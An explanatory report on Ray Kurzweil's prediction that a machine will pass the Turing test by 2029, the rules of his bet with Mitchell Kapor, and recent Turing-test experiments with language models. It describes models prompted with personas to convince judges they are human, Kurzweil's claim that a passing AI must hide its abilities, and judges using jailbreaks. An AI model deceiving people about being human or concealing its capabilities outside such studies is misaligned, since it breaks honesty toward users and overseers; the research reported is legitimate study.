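# Kurzweil's 2024 claim that language models may pass the Turing test before 2029

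## What Kurzweil predicted and what he said in 2024

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who developed early systems for optical character recognition and speech recognition. He works at Google as a principal researcher and "AI visionary". In 1999, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses by text with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil presented large language models as evidence that his prediction was on track. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In interviews about the book, he said that a computer would probably pass the test before 2029.

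Whether Kurzweil is right depends on which test he means. A five-minute chat with an untrained judge and an interview of several hours with an expert are both called Turing tests, and a machine may pass one and fail the other.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a 1950 article in the journal *Mind*. He wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with something an experimenter could check. He started from a party game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer written questions while an interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play this imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly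 after five minutes of questioning. Later writers have often treated a 30 per cent success rate for the machine as the pass mark, but Turing gave the figure as a forecast and did not set a pass mark.

Kurzweil's own description leaves the same gaps. Judges interview the AI and some people who take part for comparison, and may ask about anything. If the judges cannot tell the AI from the people "after a certain period of time", the AI has passed. Kurzweil notes that Turing did not say how to administer the test.

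### The prediction before 2024

The 1999 prediction appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and added a larger claim about what a pass would show. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis of the book's forecasts, quotes him as expecting a pass by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". In 2024 he used the phrase "valid Turing test" for such a test, which a machine can pass only if it has mastered language and common sense as humans have. He also has a bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil calls much more difficult than other interpretations of the test.

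Kurzweil often says that Stanford University called a conference to discuss the date, and that most of the experts there agreed a machine would pass the Turing test but thought it would take a hundred years. Several hundred people attended according to talks transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his appearances from 2022 to 2025, but about a thousand did according to Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024).

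In September 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, Kurzweil said that a proper test should last several hours with a judge who knows what computers can and cannot do, and he called commonsense reasoning "a key problem" for language models. By August 2023 he was more confident. He told a United Nations summit in Geneva that the models still failed at things people find easy, such as counting the letter "e" in a sentence, but that developers would fix this within a few years. He said the test would "probably be passed prior to 2029", and a little later in the same conversation he said he was sticking with 2029. He had therefore suggested an early pass about a year before his 2024 book brought the idea to a wide audience.

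### What he said in 2024

In the opening chapters of the book, Kurzweil keeps 2029 as the year he anticipates a pass. He writes that GPT-4 and Gemini are "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence" and that progress is accelerating on the parts of the test AI has not yet mastered. He also reports that forecasts on Metaculus had at times been as early as 2026, which he says places him "technically in the slow-timelines camp", but he concludes a few lines later that he remains optimistic about 2029.

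Later in the book, Kurzweil discusses three gaps in the models' abilities, which Losey (2024) summarises in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*. The models had too little contextual memory and forgot earlier parts of a conversation. They lacked common sense because they had no robust model of how the real world works. They also handled social interaction poorly, because text carries little of the tone of voice and humour that people rely on. Christopher Wink, who also published notes on the book, lists the same three gaps. According to Losey, Kurzweil expected models to overcome all three by 2029 and kept that date, though he admitted that it had begun to look pessimistic.

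Losey has a plausible explanation for why Kurzweil has stuck with 2029. Kurzweil's date is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as matching the best human experts in every field at once. Someone who requires only the ability of an average person could reasonably predict an earlier year.

Kurzweil was less precise in interviews. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2024, the host asked what had surprised him about language models. According to Coconote's machine transcript, *Insights from Ray Kurzweil on AI Future*, Kurzweil answered that he had expected them a couple of years later, mentioned his 2029 prediction, and said "it looks like it's maybe a year or two ahead of schedule". It is unclear whether "it" means the models or passing the Turing test. When the host asked whether he was revising the date, he replied, "No, I'm still saying 2029."

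He was bolder that spring in *AI escape velocity*, from the venture capital firm Bessemer, where he said of the 2029 date that "it turns out to be pessimistic". He added that many people expected a model to pass by the following year and some thought one already had. He made his plainest statement on 14 June, when the host of Science Friday asked whether a model might pass before 2029. Kurzweil said he saw no reason to change his prediction, "but it probably will happen sooner than that".

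These remarks are more consistent than they seem. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass *by* 2029, so a pass in 2027 would fulfil the prediction. In 2024 he kept that deadline but said in interviews that he expected a machine to pass sooner. He never named an earlier year himself, and anyone who attributes one to the book has confused it with the interviews.

### The argument from computing

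Kurzweil's case that language models support his prediction rests mainly on a chart. It shows how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar bought on the best machine available at each point. The figure rose from 0.000007 in 1939, on a relay computer by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, to about 135 billion in 2023. The points fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth, and Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. He also writes that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as when his 2005 book came out, which implies nearly the same doubling time.

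Kurzweil is careless with the numbers in conversation. On Science Friday he described the growth from Zuse's machine to 135 billion calculations per dollar as 75-quadrillionfold, but the division gives about 19 quadrillion. The larger figure belongs to a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per dollar, which he cited that October. The units also differ, since an operation on a relay machine is hardly the same as one on a chip built for neural networks. These problems barely affect the overall trend. Computing became enormously cheaper, and language models of the present size would have been unaffordable otherwise.

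To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a human mind requires, and he has given very different estimates. On Science Friday he put it at "about a trillion calculations per second" and said the curve would reach that level in 2029. AI Impacts reports that in his 2005 book he estimated all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ computations per second. Dividing by the roughly 6.5 billion people alive at the time gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ each, some fifteen thousand times the figure he gave on the radio.

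The two are closer if he meant a trillion calculations per second *per dollar*, the unit of his chart. A trillion is a little under three doublings from the 2023 figure of 135 billion, or about four years, so the trend would reach it in 2027 or 2028, which is close to 2029. A brain's worth of computing, around 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would then cost about $10,000. But the Turing test does not require a cheap machine, and at 2023 prices the same capacity cost about $74,000, a small sum for an AI company. By Kurzweil's own 2005 estimate, then, the hardware for a pass was affordable well before 2029, and the calculation gives that date only if one first assumes a price for the machine.

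The trend in computing power per dollar has held, but it is running a few years behind the projection in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. At one doubling every sixteen months, the 2023 figure of 135 billion computations per second per dollar would reach that level in about 2036. Starting from the newer Nvidia chip gives about 2034. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 makes either date less than a year earlier.

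By 2024 Kurzweil had partly moved to another measure, the number of connections in the network. He guessed that GPT-4 had about 400 billion and said that a trillion, or a few trillion, would be enough for human-level performance. He told Bessemer, "I think we have the calculations. We don't have the data." If that is right, the supply of good training data had become the limit, and a chart of computing prices cannot be used to predict when there will be enough.

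### Milestones and forecasts

Kurzweil also argues from milestones, writing that for a machine to pass a valid test by 2029, AI would need "a great variety of intellectual achievements" by 2020, and that this happened. His examples are the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, radiology and drug discovery. These achievements were real, but most of the systems did one thing each, and skill at Go is little evidence that a program can hold a conversation. Watson, the IBM program that won at *Jeopardy!*, also showed viewers its second and third guesses, which Wink, drawing on the book, notes were often laughably wrong. GPT-4 and Gemini are much better evidence for the prediction because each handles many subjects in ordinary language, but they came out in 2023, too late to count among the milestones for 2020. Because "a great variety" does not refer to a specific list, it is also hard to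 see what would have counted as falling short.

Kurzweil also points to a shift in expert opinion. In a 2018 survey he cites, AI experts collectively expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. He says Metaculus forecasters put the date in the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting the book, agreed with his 2029 date by May 2022, and later went as low as 2026. The shift began before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

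How much the forecast supports Kurzweil depends on what the forecasters were asked, which he does not say in his main text. Metaculus has run more than one question on general AI, some with much easier criteria than others, and the answers have differed by years. A forecast for a "weakly general" system is not a forecast for passing a valid Turing test. Kurzweil also overstated the support for his date in Geneva in 2023, when he said that the consensus of AI experts around the world was now 2029. His book's source for that year is a website where anyone can forecast. The forecasters changed their minds because they had seen language models, so their agreement is not evidence independent of the models.

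### A different route to the same date

In 2005 Kurzweil called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and described the software of intelligence as even more critical. He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, he reasoned that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. Understanding of the brain would therefore grow exponentially and be ready when the hardware was.

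AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil had shown the software would develop fast "in some sense" but had never measured its progress in years or compared it with the hardware, so nobody could tell whether the software would be ready in time. It also named Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen among those who disputed that the relevant understanding was growing exponentially.

Language models bypassed this argument, because their developers trained them on text from the web without using brain scans. At South by Southwest the host asked whether the models had taught us anything about our own brains. Kurzweil answered that the brain has different ways of implementing its different parts and "we actually don't need that". In a language model all the connections are alike, he said, and "it doesn't really matter how they're organized". He could have defended the older view, since in the book he describes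 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex. But that resemblance is loose and falls far short of copying the brain region by region.

If a machine passes a valid test by the end of 2029, Kurzweil's prediction will have been right, however the machine was developed. But how it was developed affects how much to trust his method. His general idea that cheap computing would make machine intelligence possible within decades, when most experts were thinking of a century, has done well. His account of where the software would come from has not, so the agreement between his date and events is partly due to luck.

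Kurzweil's usual reply to sceptics is that they keep changing what counts as intelligence. His example in the book is Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In October 2014 Poggio said that describing the content of an image would be among the most intellectually challenging things for a machine to do, and estimated that it was at least two decades away. Google presented a system that could do it the next month. When a *New Yorker* writer asked him about this, Poggio retreated, by Kurzweil's account, to doubting whether the ability amounted to true intelligence. Kurzweil says that everyone tends to see a task as uniquely human until a machine does it, and then to see it as easy.

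This is a good answer to anyone who says a particular ability is out of reach, and there have been many more examples of it in the last few years. It is a weaker answer to someone who asks whether a given test was hard enough. In 2022 Kurzweil himself asked for a test lasting several hours with an expert judge, so someone who doubts that a short chat shows human-level common sense is not changing the standard.

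### What he expects a pass to look like

Kurzweil has long held that a machine will have to hide its abilities to pass. If it "could correctly solve any math problem instantly", he writes, the judge would know at once that it was an AI. At South by Southwest he said "you have to dumb it down". He infers that any AI at the level of the Turing test will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. That may be true for a long test with expert judges, but it isn't true in general, since a program can also fool a casual judge by knowing very little and being evasive about it. He could still tell the same audience that the Turing test is "actually not that significant" and that AGI matters more, because a system that outperforms every human would fail the test if it didn't hide its abilities.

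Kurzweil also does not expect a single moment of success. *Passing the Turing Test*, a piece from his earlier book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, opens with an invented news report in which scientists celebrate the pass and a lifelong critic of AI admits defeat. Kurzweil then says that the real event will almost certainly get no such coverage. In 2024 he described a process in which some people claim a pass and others reject it, but the claims continue until everybody accepts them. At South by Southwest he estimated that this would take two or three years. In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis suggested to him that machines had passed Turing's original test some time ago without anyone noticing. Kurzweil agreed and said that it would take perhaps four or five more years for this to become obvious.

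So "sooner" can refer to the first credible claims that a machine has passed, and "2029" to the general acceptance that he thinks will follow. His later statements fit this reading. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), which collects that year's interviews from a technology podcast, he said that he had expected about five years of disputed claims, that this period had begun, and that by 2029 everyone would believe that a machine had passed. He saw "no reason" to adjust the date, and said the models had not quite achieved a consistent personality. He said much the same about AGI in 2026. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that people "really won't be convinced in 2026", might be in 2027 or 2028, and will all accept it by 2029.

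People already disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test, and Rapaport (2025), an essay on the subject, starts from that disagreement. But a prediction that allows for both claims of success and denials is hard to get wrong before 2029, and even in 2029 someone would have to decide whether "everybody" agrees. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor avoids that problem because the two men wrote down in advance who would judge and for how long.

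## The terms of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil made the first bet on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. Kapor supports the proposition, which Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) state in *Bet 1*: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The $20,000 in stakes goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Wired reported at the launch that Long Bets treats all stakes as charitable donations from the day of the bet, so neither man will get his money back.

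The detailed rules define "by 2029" as before the end of that year. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test by then, and otherwise Kapor wins. Kurzweil prepared the rules in consultation with Kapor, and his website, KurzweilAI, published them as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

### Who takes part

A committee of three people runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their designees, hold two of the seats and choose the third member, who should represent a "middle ground" position. Long Now chooses if they cannot agree. The four candidates are the computer and three human foils, who take part for comparison. The committee appoints the foils and three judges, who must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

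The rules require committee members, judges and foils to be "Human", defined as a biological person, as understood in 2001, without machine-enhanced intelligence. This rules out enhancement by external computers or brain implants, and another clause excludes genetic enhancement beyond the human level of 2001. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalled that the rules took months to negotiate and that even "machine" and "human" were hard to define. One question was whether a judge could have nonbiological thinking processes in their brain.

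The rules include no reason for the ban, but the test would make little sense without it. If a foil took answers from a chatbot, the judges would be comparing one machine with another. If a judge used detection software, the result would depend partly on that software. Read literally, the definition might exclude anyone whose thinking a computer has ever improved, leaving few eligible people. The committee would probably have to read it as a ban on machine help during the test.

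The definition of "Computer" is much looser. It covers any nonbiological intelligence, hardware and software together, that contains no human being or biological neurons, though simulated neurons are allowed. There is no limit on size or cost, so Kurzweil could enter a very expensive system or several models working together.

### The interviews

Each of the three judges interviews each of the four candidates for two hours in a text chat similar to instant messaging. One trial therefore takes eight hours of interviews per judge, or 24 hours in total. A session must have at least three trials, so it takes at least 72 hours of interviews.

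The judges may ask about anything. The foils are told to respond in as human a way as possible, and the computer is meant to do the same. All four candidates may invent their life histories, so a judge who catches one doing so has not necessarily found the machine.

### The two conditions for a pass

After the interviews, each judge decides whether each candidate is human or machine. The computer meets the first condition if at least two of the three judges call it human.

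Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer meets the second condition if the median of its three ranks equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two foils. It must meet both conditions to pass.

Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
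| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 equals foil B's and exceeds foil C's, so it meets the ranking condition even though foil A did better. If at least two judges also called it human, it passes the test.

If all three judges call the computer human but each ranks it the least human of the four candidates, it still fails, because its median rank is 1 and every foil's is at least 2. The ranking protects Kapor against lenient judges, since a judge who calls all four candidates human must still put one of them last.

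If two of the three judges place the computer in the top two of the four candidates, it always meets the ranking condition, because at most one foil can have a higher median rank. If two judges place it last, it always fails the condition. If its median rank is 2, it meets the condition only when two of the foils also have median ranks of 2 or lower.

### What the rules leave open

The committee writes the judges' instructions, and the rules do not specify whether the judges will know that exactly one candidate is a machine. If they know, each judge will presumably call the lowest-ranked candidate the machine and the other three human. The first condition then adds nothing, because a computer that meets the ranking condition can have been ranked last by at most one judge, so at least two judges will have called it human. If the judges do not know, a suspicious judge might call two or three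 candidates machines, and a computer could rank well but still get too few human verdicts.

A larger gap is that the rules do not specify how many of the three or more trials the computer must pass. This matters because luck plays a large part in a single trial. If judges could not tell a machine from the foils at all and ranked the four candidates in random order, the machine would meet the ranking condition with a probability of 9/16, or about 56 per cent. (It has a 1/2 chance of a median of 3 or 4, which always succeeds, and a 1/16 chance of succeeding with a median of 2.) If the judges know that there is one machine, this is also its chance of passing the trial.

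Over three independent trials, a perfect imitator would have about a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one, a 59 per cent chance of passing at least two and an 18 per cent chance of passing all three. Kurzweil could therefore lose even with such a machine if the committee required success in every trial. The two conditions refer to a single round of interviews, which suggests that one successful trial might be enough, but then it is unclear why a session needs three.

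The rules also do not require the judges to know anything about AI. The committee picks them using its "best judgment". Both men seem to have had capable judges in mind, since Kapor wrote of "a smart judge bent on exposing it" and Kurzweil assumed in his argument that the judge was competent. An expert who knows the typical mistakes of language models would be much harder to fool than an intelligent person who rarely uses them, and the rules permit either. If the two sides disagreed about whom to appoint, the third committee member would probably decide.

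### Early sessions and changes to the rules

Kurzweil or his designee, another committee member, or Long Now can call a session at any time, including before 2029, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. If Kurzweil or a committee member calls an early session, that person must pay for it or raise the money. Long Now can refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one if it finds them too great a burden. The rules exempt the caller from paying for the final session in 2029 but do not specify who must pay instead.

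These terms favour Kurzweil. He wins the bet if a computer passes once, and a failed session costs him only the expense of holding it, so every early session gives him an extra chance. Kapor cannot win before the end of 2029 unless Kurzweil concedes.

Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either of them is unavailable. According to KurzweilAI, changes are allowed only if the rules are inconsistent, conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence, are unfair, or are infeasible. Saving money would not be enough reason to shorten the interviews, for example, unless the full length proved unworkable. But "unfair" is broad, and either man can block any change while both are available.

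If either man cannot serve on the committee or name a designee, Long Now must try to appoint someone who shares the views in his essay for the bet, so the two essays could still affect how the test is run.

### Why each man expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer cannot pass for a person because it has not lived as one. People have bodies and know what physical things look, sound, smell, taste and feel like. Kapor held that such experiences are the basis of memory and identity, and that people talk about them in many meaningful ways. He argued that a judge would expose a machine without them by asking about the most human parts of life. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil answered that machines would have bodies too, in both real and virtual reality.

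Kapor and Kurzweil agreed more about emotion. Kapor called it at least as basic as cognition, because feelings limit what a person can think. Kurzweil accepted this and described responding appropriately to emotion as the most complex thing people do, but he saw no reason why scientists could not understand the biology behind it and reproduce it in a machine. Kapor objected that the brain's links with the endocrine system, which regulates emotion through hormones, were still virtually unknown. Kurzweil replied that this system was far simpler than the brain and carried information slowly, so it would add little to the task.

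Kapor also pointed out that people are conscious and can reflect on themselves. Kurzweil distinguished real inner experience from the behaviour that goes with it. The Turing test measures behaviour, so a machine only needs to model itself and its relations with others well enough to talk about them. This answer is sufficient for the bet, since the judges see only text.

Kapor's best argument was about how a machine would learn. Kurzweil had written in his essay for *Bet 1* that once an AI had basic language skills, it could read all human literature and absorb millions of websites. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning they have never written it down and could not fully put it into words. A machine that had scanned a library would lack this knowledge, and a judge could expose it by finding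 the gaps. Kurzweil called this Kapor's "most compelling argument". He agreed that most experience is not book learning, but expected AIs with bodies to learn by dealing with people directly and by observing human interaction over the web.

Language models learned to converse mainly from text, without bodies, which is close to the method that Kapor said would fail. His argument is also weaker for a written test. Tacit knowledge helps the human foils only as far as they can put it into words, and people have already written a great deal about pain, hunger and embarrassment. A judge might do better to ask about a physical experience that nobody has written about, which a person could answer by imagining it or trying it out. Two hours is long enough to ask many such questions.

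Kapor was also wary of the field's record. Programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems raised hopes in the 1950s, and so did expert systems, which tried to capture specialists' knowledge, in the 1980s. Both times the most ambitious predictions failed. Kurzweil agreed about expert systems but said that human intelligence depends mainly on recognising patterns, which requires a completely different approach. He was right about that, since language models learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by experts.

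Kurzweil thought the test was harder for a machine than for a person, because the machine has to invent a human past and keep it consistent, while a foil can remember one. He concluded that an AI would need to surpass human intelligence to pass "a valid Turing test", and added, "that's what I'm betting on". He also believed that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without full human-level intelligence. Under the rules, however, Kurzweil would still win if a machine met both conditions by clever evasion.

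### The Eugene Goostman claim

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It played a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* that it had fooled 33 per cent of the judges. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, objected that the conversations lasted only five minutes and that the judges had correctly identified the program almost 70 per cent of the time.

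People around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he told them this was premature. Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor who announced the result, had stressed that the conversations were unrestricted. Kurzweil replied that the boy's age and limited English were in effect a restriction, because they excused poor answers. He added that a program was very likely to fool naive judges in five minutes.

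Kurzweil also chatted with the program himself. When he asked how many marbles were in a bowl after he added two to the two already there, it replied that it had forgotten the exact number. It gave almost the same answer when he later asked about three boxes with two marbles in each. It also repeatedly said that he had not told it where he lived, although he had. A judge with two hours would easily have recognized such a program as a machine.

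Kurzweil had expected such disputed claims since at least 2005, when he wrote that "knowledgeable observers, probably including myself" would debunk the early ones. He rejected this one even though it would have helped him, which is good evidence that he took the stricter standard seriously. Kapor agreed with him. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), an item in Kurzweil's press archive, Long Now asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor replied, "Not at all".

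### Where the bet stands

As of early December 2026, the bet appears unresolved. There are no public reports that anyone has called a session or that either man has conceded, and the Long Bets entry showed no outcome in April 2026. Metaculus' forecasting question on the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2030.

Kurzweil discussed the bet in a March 2025 interview with host Leo Laporte (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025). Laporte asked when a machine would pass the Turing test, and Kurzweil gave the 2029 deadline without claiming to have won already. He also said the test was "not very well defined", although the bet has its own detailed rules.

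## Turing-test experiments with language models

Since 2023, researchers have been giving language models Turing tests with interviews much shorter than the bet's two hours per candidate. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known experiments. In their two-party tests, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human or machine. In their three-party tests, the judge talks to one human and one machine and must choose which is the human. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which judges decide the machine is human.

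### Two-party tests

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen ran the test as a public online game. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for real people, 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and 20 per cent for GPT-3.5.

Jones and Bergen (2024) then ran a controlled experiment, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited about 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judge had one chat of up to five minutes with a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, with about a hundred judges for each. The researchers prompted the two language models to play a sassy young person who typed in lowercase, made spelling mistakes, was bad at maths and didn't take the game very seriously. The software delayed each reply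 by roughly the time a person would need to type it.

Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. GPT-3.5 had done far worse in the 2023 game. Much of its improvement may be due to the new prompt, which was adapted from GPT-4's best one.

Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because judges called it human at a rate not significantly different from 50 per cent, while ELIZA's rate was clearly lower. The judges could still distinguish GPT-4 from people somewhat, since they called real people human significantly more often. If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, the judges would have been right between 56 and 57 per cent of the time. By the time Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published the study under the same title, they had repeated it with students and the newer GPT-4o. In the repeat, the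 gap had closed, with judges calling GPT-4o human 77 per cent of the time and real people 71 per cent.

Machines scored lower in a much larger two-party game. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report in *Who are you?* that more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a model using a persona prompt. Players recognised the machine in 60 per cent of the games in which they faced one.

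### The three-party test

A two-party pass rate depends partly on how readily judges say "human". The three-party test removes this problem, because the judge knows that exactly one partner is a person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will identify the machine as the person 50 per cent of the time by chance.

Jones and Bergen (2025) released their three-party results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, who each played four rounds as a judge and four as a human foil. The judge had five minutes to question both partners on a split screen. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played with and without a persona prompt, which this time described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, the models still received the rules of the game, some recent news and the instruction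 to convince the judge that they were human. The pass rates over 1,023 games were:

| Machine | Prolific | Students | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

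The journal *PNAS* published the study in May 2026 as Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). That version left these figures unchanged and added a third experiment with longer conversations.

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored significantly above chance among both students and Prolific participants. LLaMa did so only among Prolific participants, and its 45 per cent among students was not significantly below chance. Both models passed by Jones and Bergen's criterion.

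A score as high as 73 per cent means that the judges noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human foils but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and that GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. They accept that, in one sense, a machine that differs from people has failed a test of indistinguishability, even if it differs by seeming more human. They reply that people differ in this way too, so if two people competed, judges might well choose one more often. They also suggest that the foils might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

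### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the three-party games, asking about the partner's day or job, for example. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the partner was human in 19 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style or the flow of the conversation.

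The most successful judges did something odd, such as typing nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

Questions about human experience were among the least effective, although Kapor had expected them to expose a machine. In the 2024 two-party study, judges who asked them had been right 75 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text includes a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Such questions may still work when the judges share an unusual experience. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model used climbing slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear.

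### Longer and stricter tests

Five minutes is little time to question two partners. In the median three-party game, each conversation had eight messages, so the judge saw about four replies from each partner. Jones and Bergen defend the limit as a convention that goes back to the five minutes in Turing's forecast, but they also ran the third experiment to test whether more time would help.

In that experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 had a pass rate of 59 per cent and LLaMa 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA. The median conversation had 22 messages, and judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. LLaMa's pass rate on Prolific had been 65 per cent in the shorter games, but a fall of that size could easily be due to chance. The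 experiment is good evidence that the models had not passed merely because the judges ran out of time. It does not rule out that they would fail after an hour or two, and Jones and Bergen say that such tests might be more demanding.

Temtsin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit and used Turing's original comparison, under which a machine passes if judges are wrong about it as often as they are when a man imitates a woman. All but one of the participants identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine, so it failed badly by this standard.

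The lack of a time limit may have helped the judges, but the models in Jones and Bergen's third experiment passed even after 15 minutes of questioning. GPT-4-Turbo's failure is more likely due to the model and the prompt. It was older than the models that passed, and Temtsin and colleagues object to persona prompts. GPT-4o without a persona also did badly in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The failure is therefore evidence about an older model, but only weak evidence about newer ones with better instructions.

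Segersven and Henttonen tested GPT-5.2 in Finland in May 2026, using games of 30 to 100 minutes, much longer than Jones and Bergen's. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish is less common than English in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine instead, and three were too unsure to count either way.

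This result is weaker than the length of the games suggests. Every participant was answering another judge's questions at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions. The platform also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. With only 33 firm verdicts, the judges' true success rate could be from about one third to two thirds. The experiment also didn't include a weaker program such as ELIZA, so it didn't check whether these judges could recognise a machine that was easy to spot.

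Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by having their system imitate one of the researchers to friends and colleagues, who were also talking to the real person. The system used ten years of the researcher's messages, and conversations could last up to ten minutes. The judges chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend imitating the same researcher, and the judges preferred the system in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the researchers treat both as only suggestive.

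Judges have also identified the machines more often in other formats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in groups and judged one another, and the models only sometimes passed as human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of speech systems in spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73 per cent of the time, while the best of nine AI judges was right 63 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet uses text, so a machine could win it without a convincing voice.

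### Untrained judges

Most of the judges in these experiments were ordinary people with little to gain from a correct answer. Turing would have accepted them, because he said in a 1952 broadcast that the jury should not be expert about machines. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others in the 2024 study or in any of the three-party experiments.

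Self-reported knowledge of chatbots is a poor substitute for expertise, however. These judges had no training, and in the 2023 game, people who knew more about language models or had more practice tended to be better at detection. The success of jailbreaks and nonsense messages suggests that experts might use them more often. Jones and Bergen recommend recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying people for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback.

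The Finnish games give a more specific reason to think training would help. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 verdicts, one for each question a judge asked, by the kind of evidence the judge had relied on. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, largely because they took slang and loose grammar as signs of a person. One judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves, and picked out the equivalent of "gonna" and a missing comma. A judge could learn to ignore slang in a few minutes. Judges did better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings. They also did better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, although that result was not quite statistically significant.

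### Dependence on the persona prompt

GPT-4.5's pass rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent when it was prompted to adopt a persona. A critic can reasonably credit part of that result to the people who wrote the prompt. They had also chosen it, along with the two models, after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

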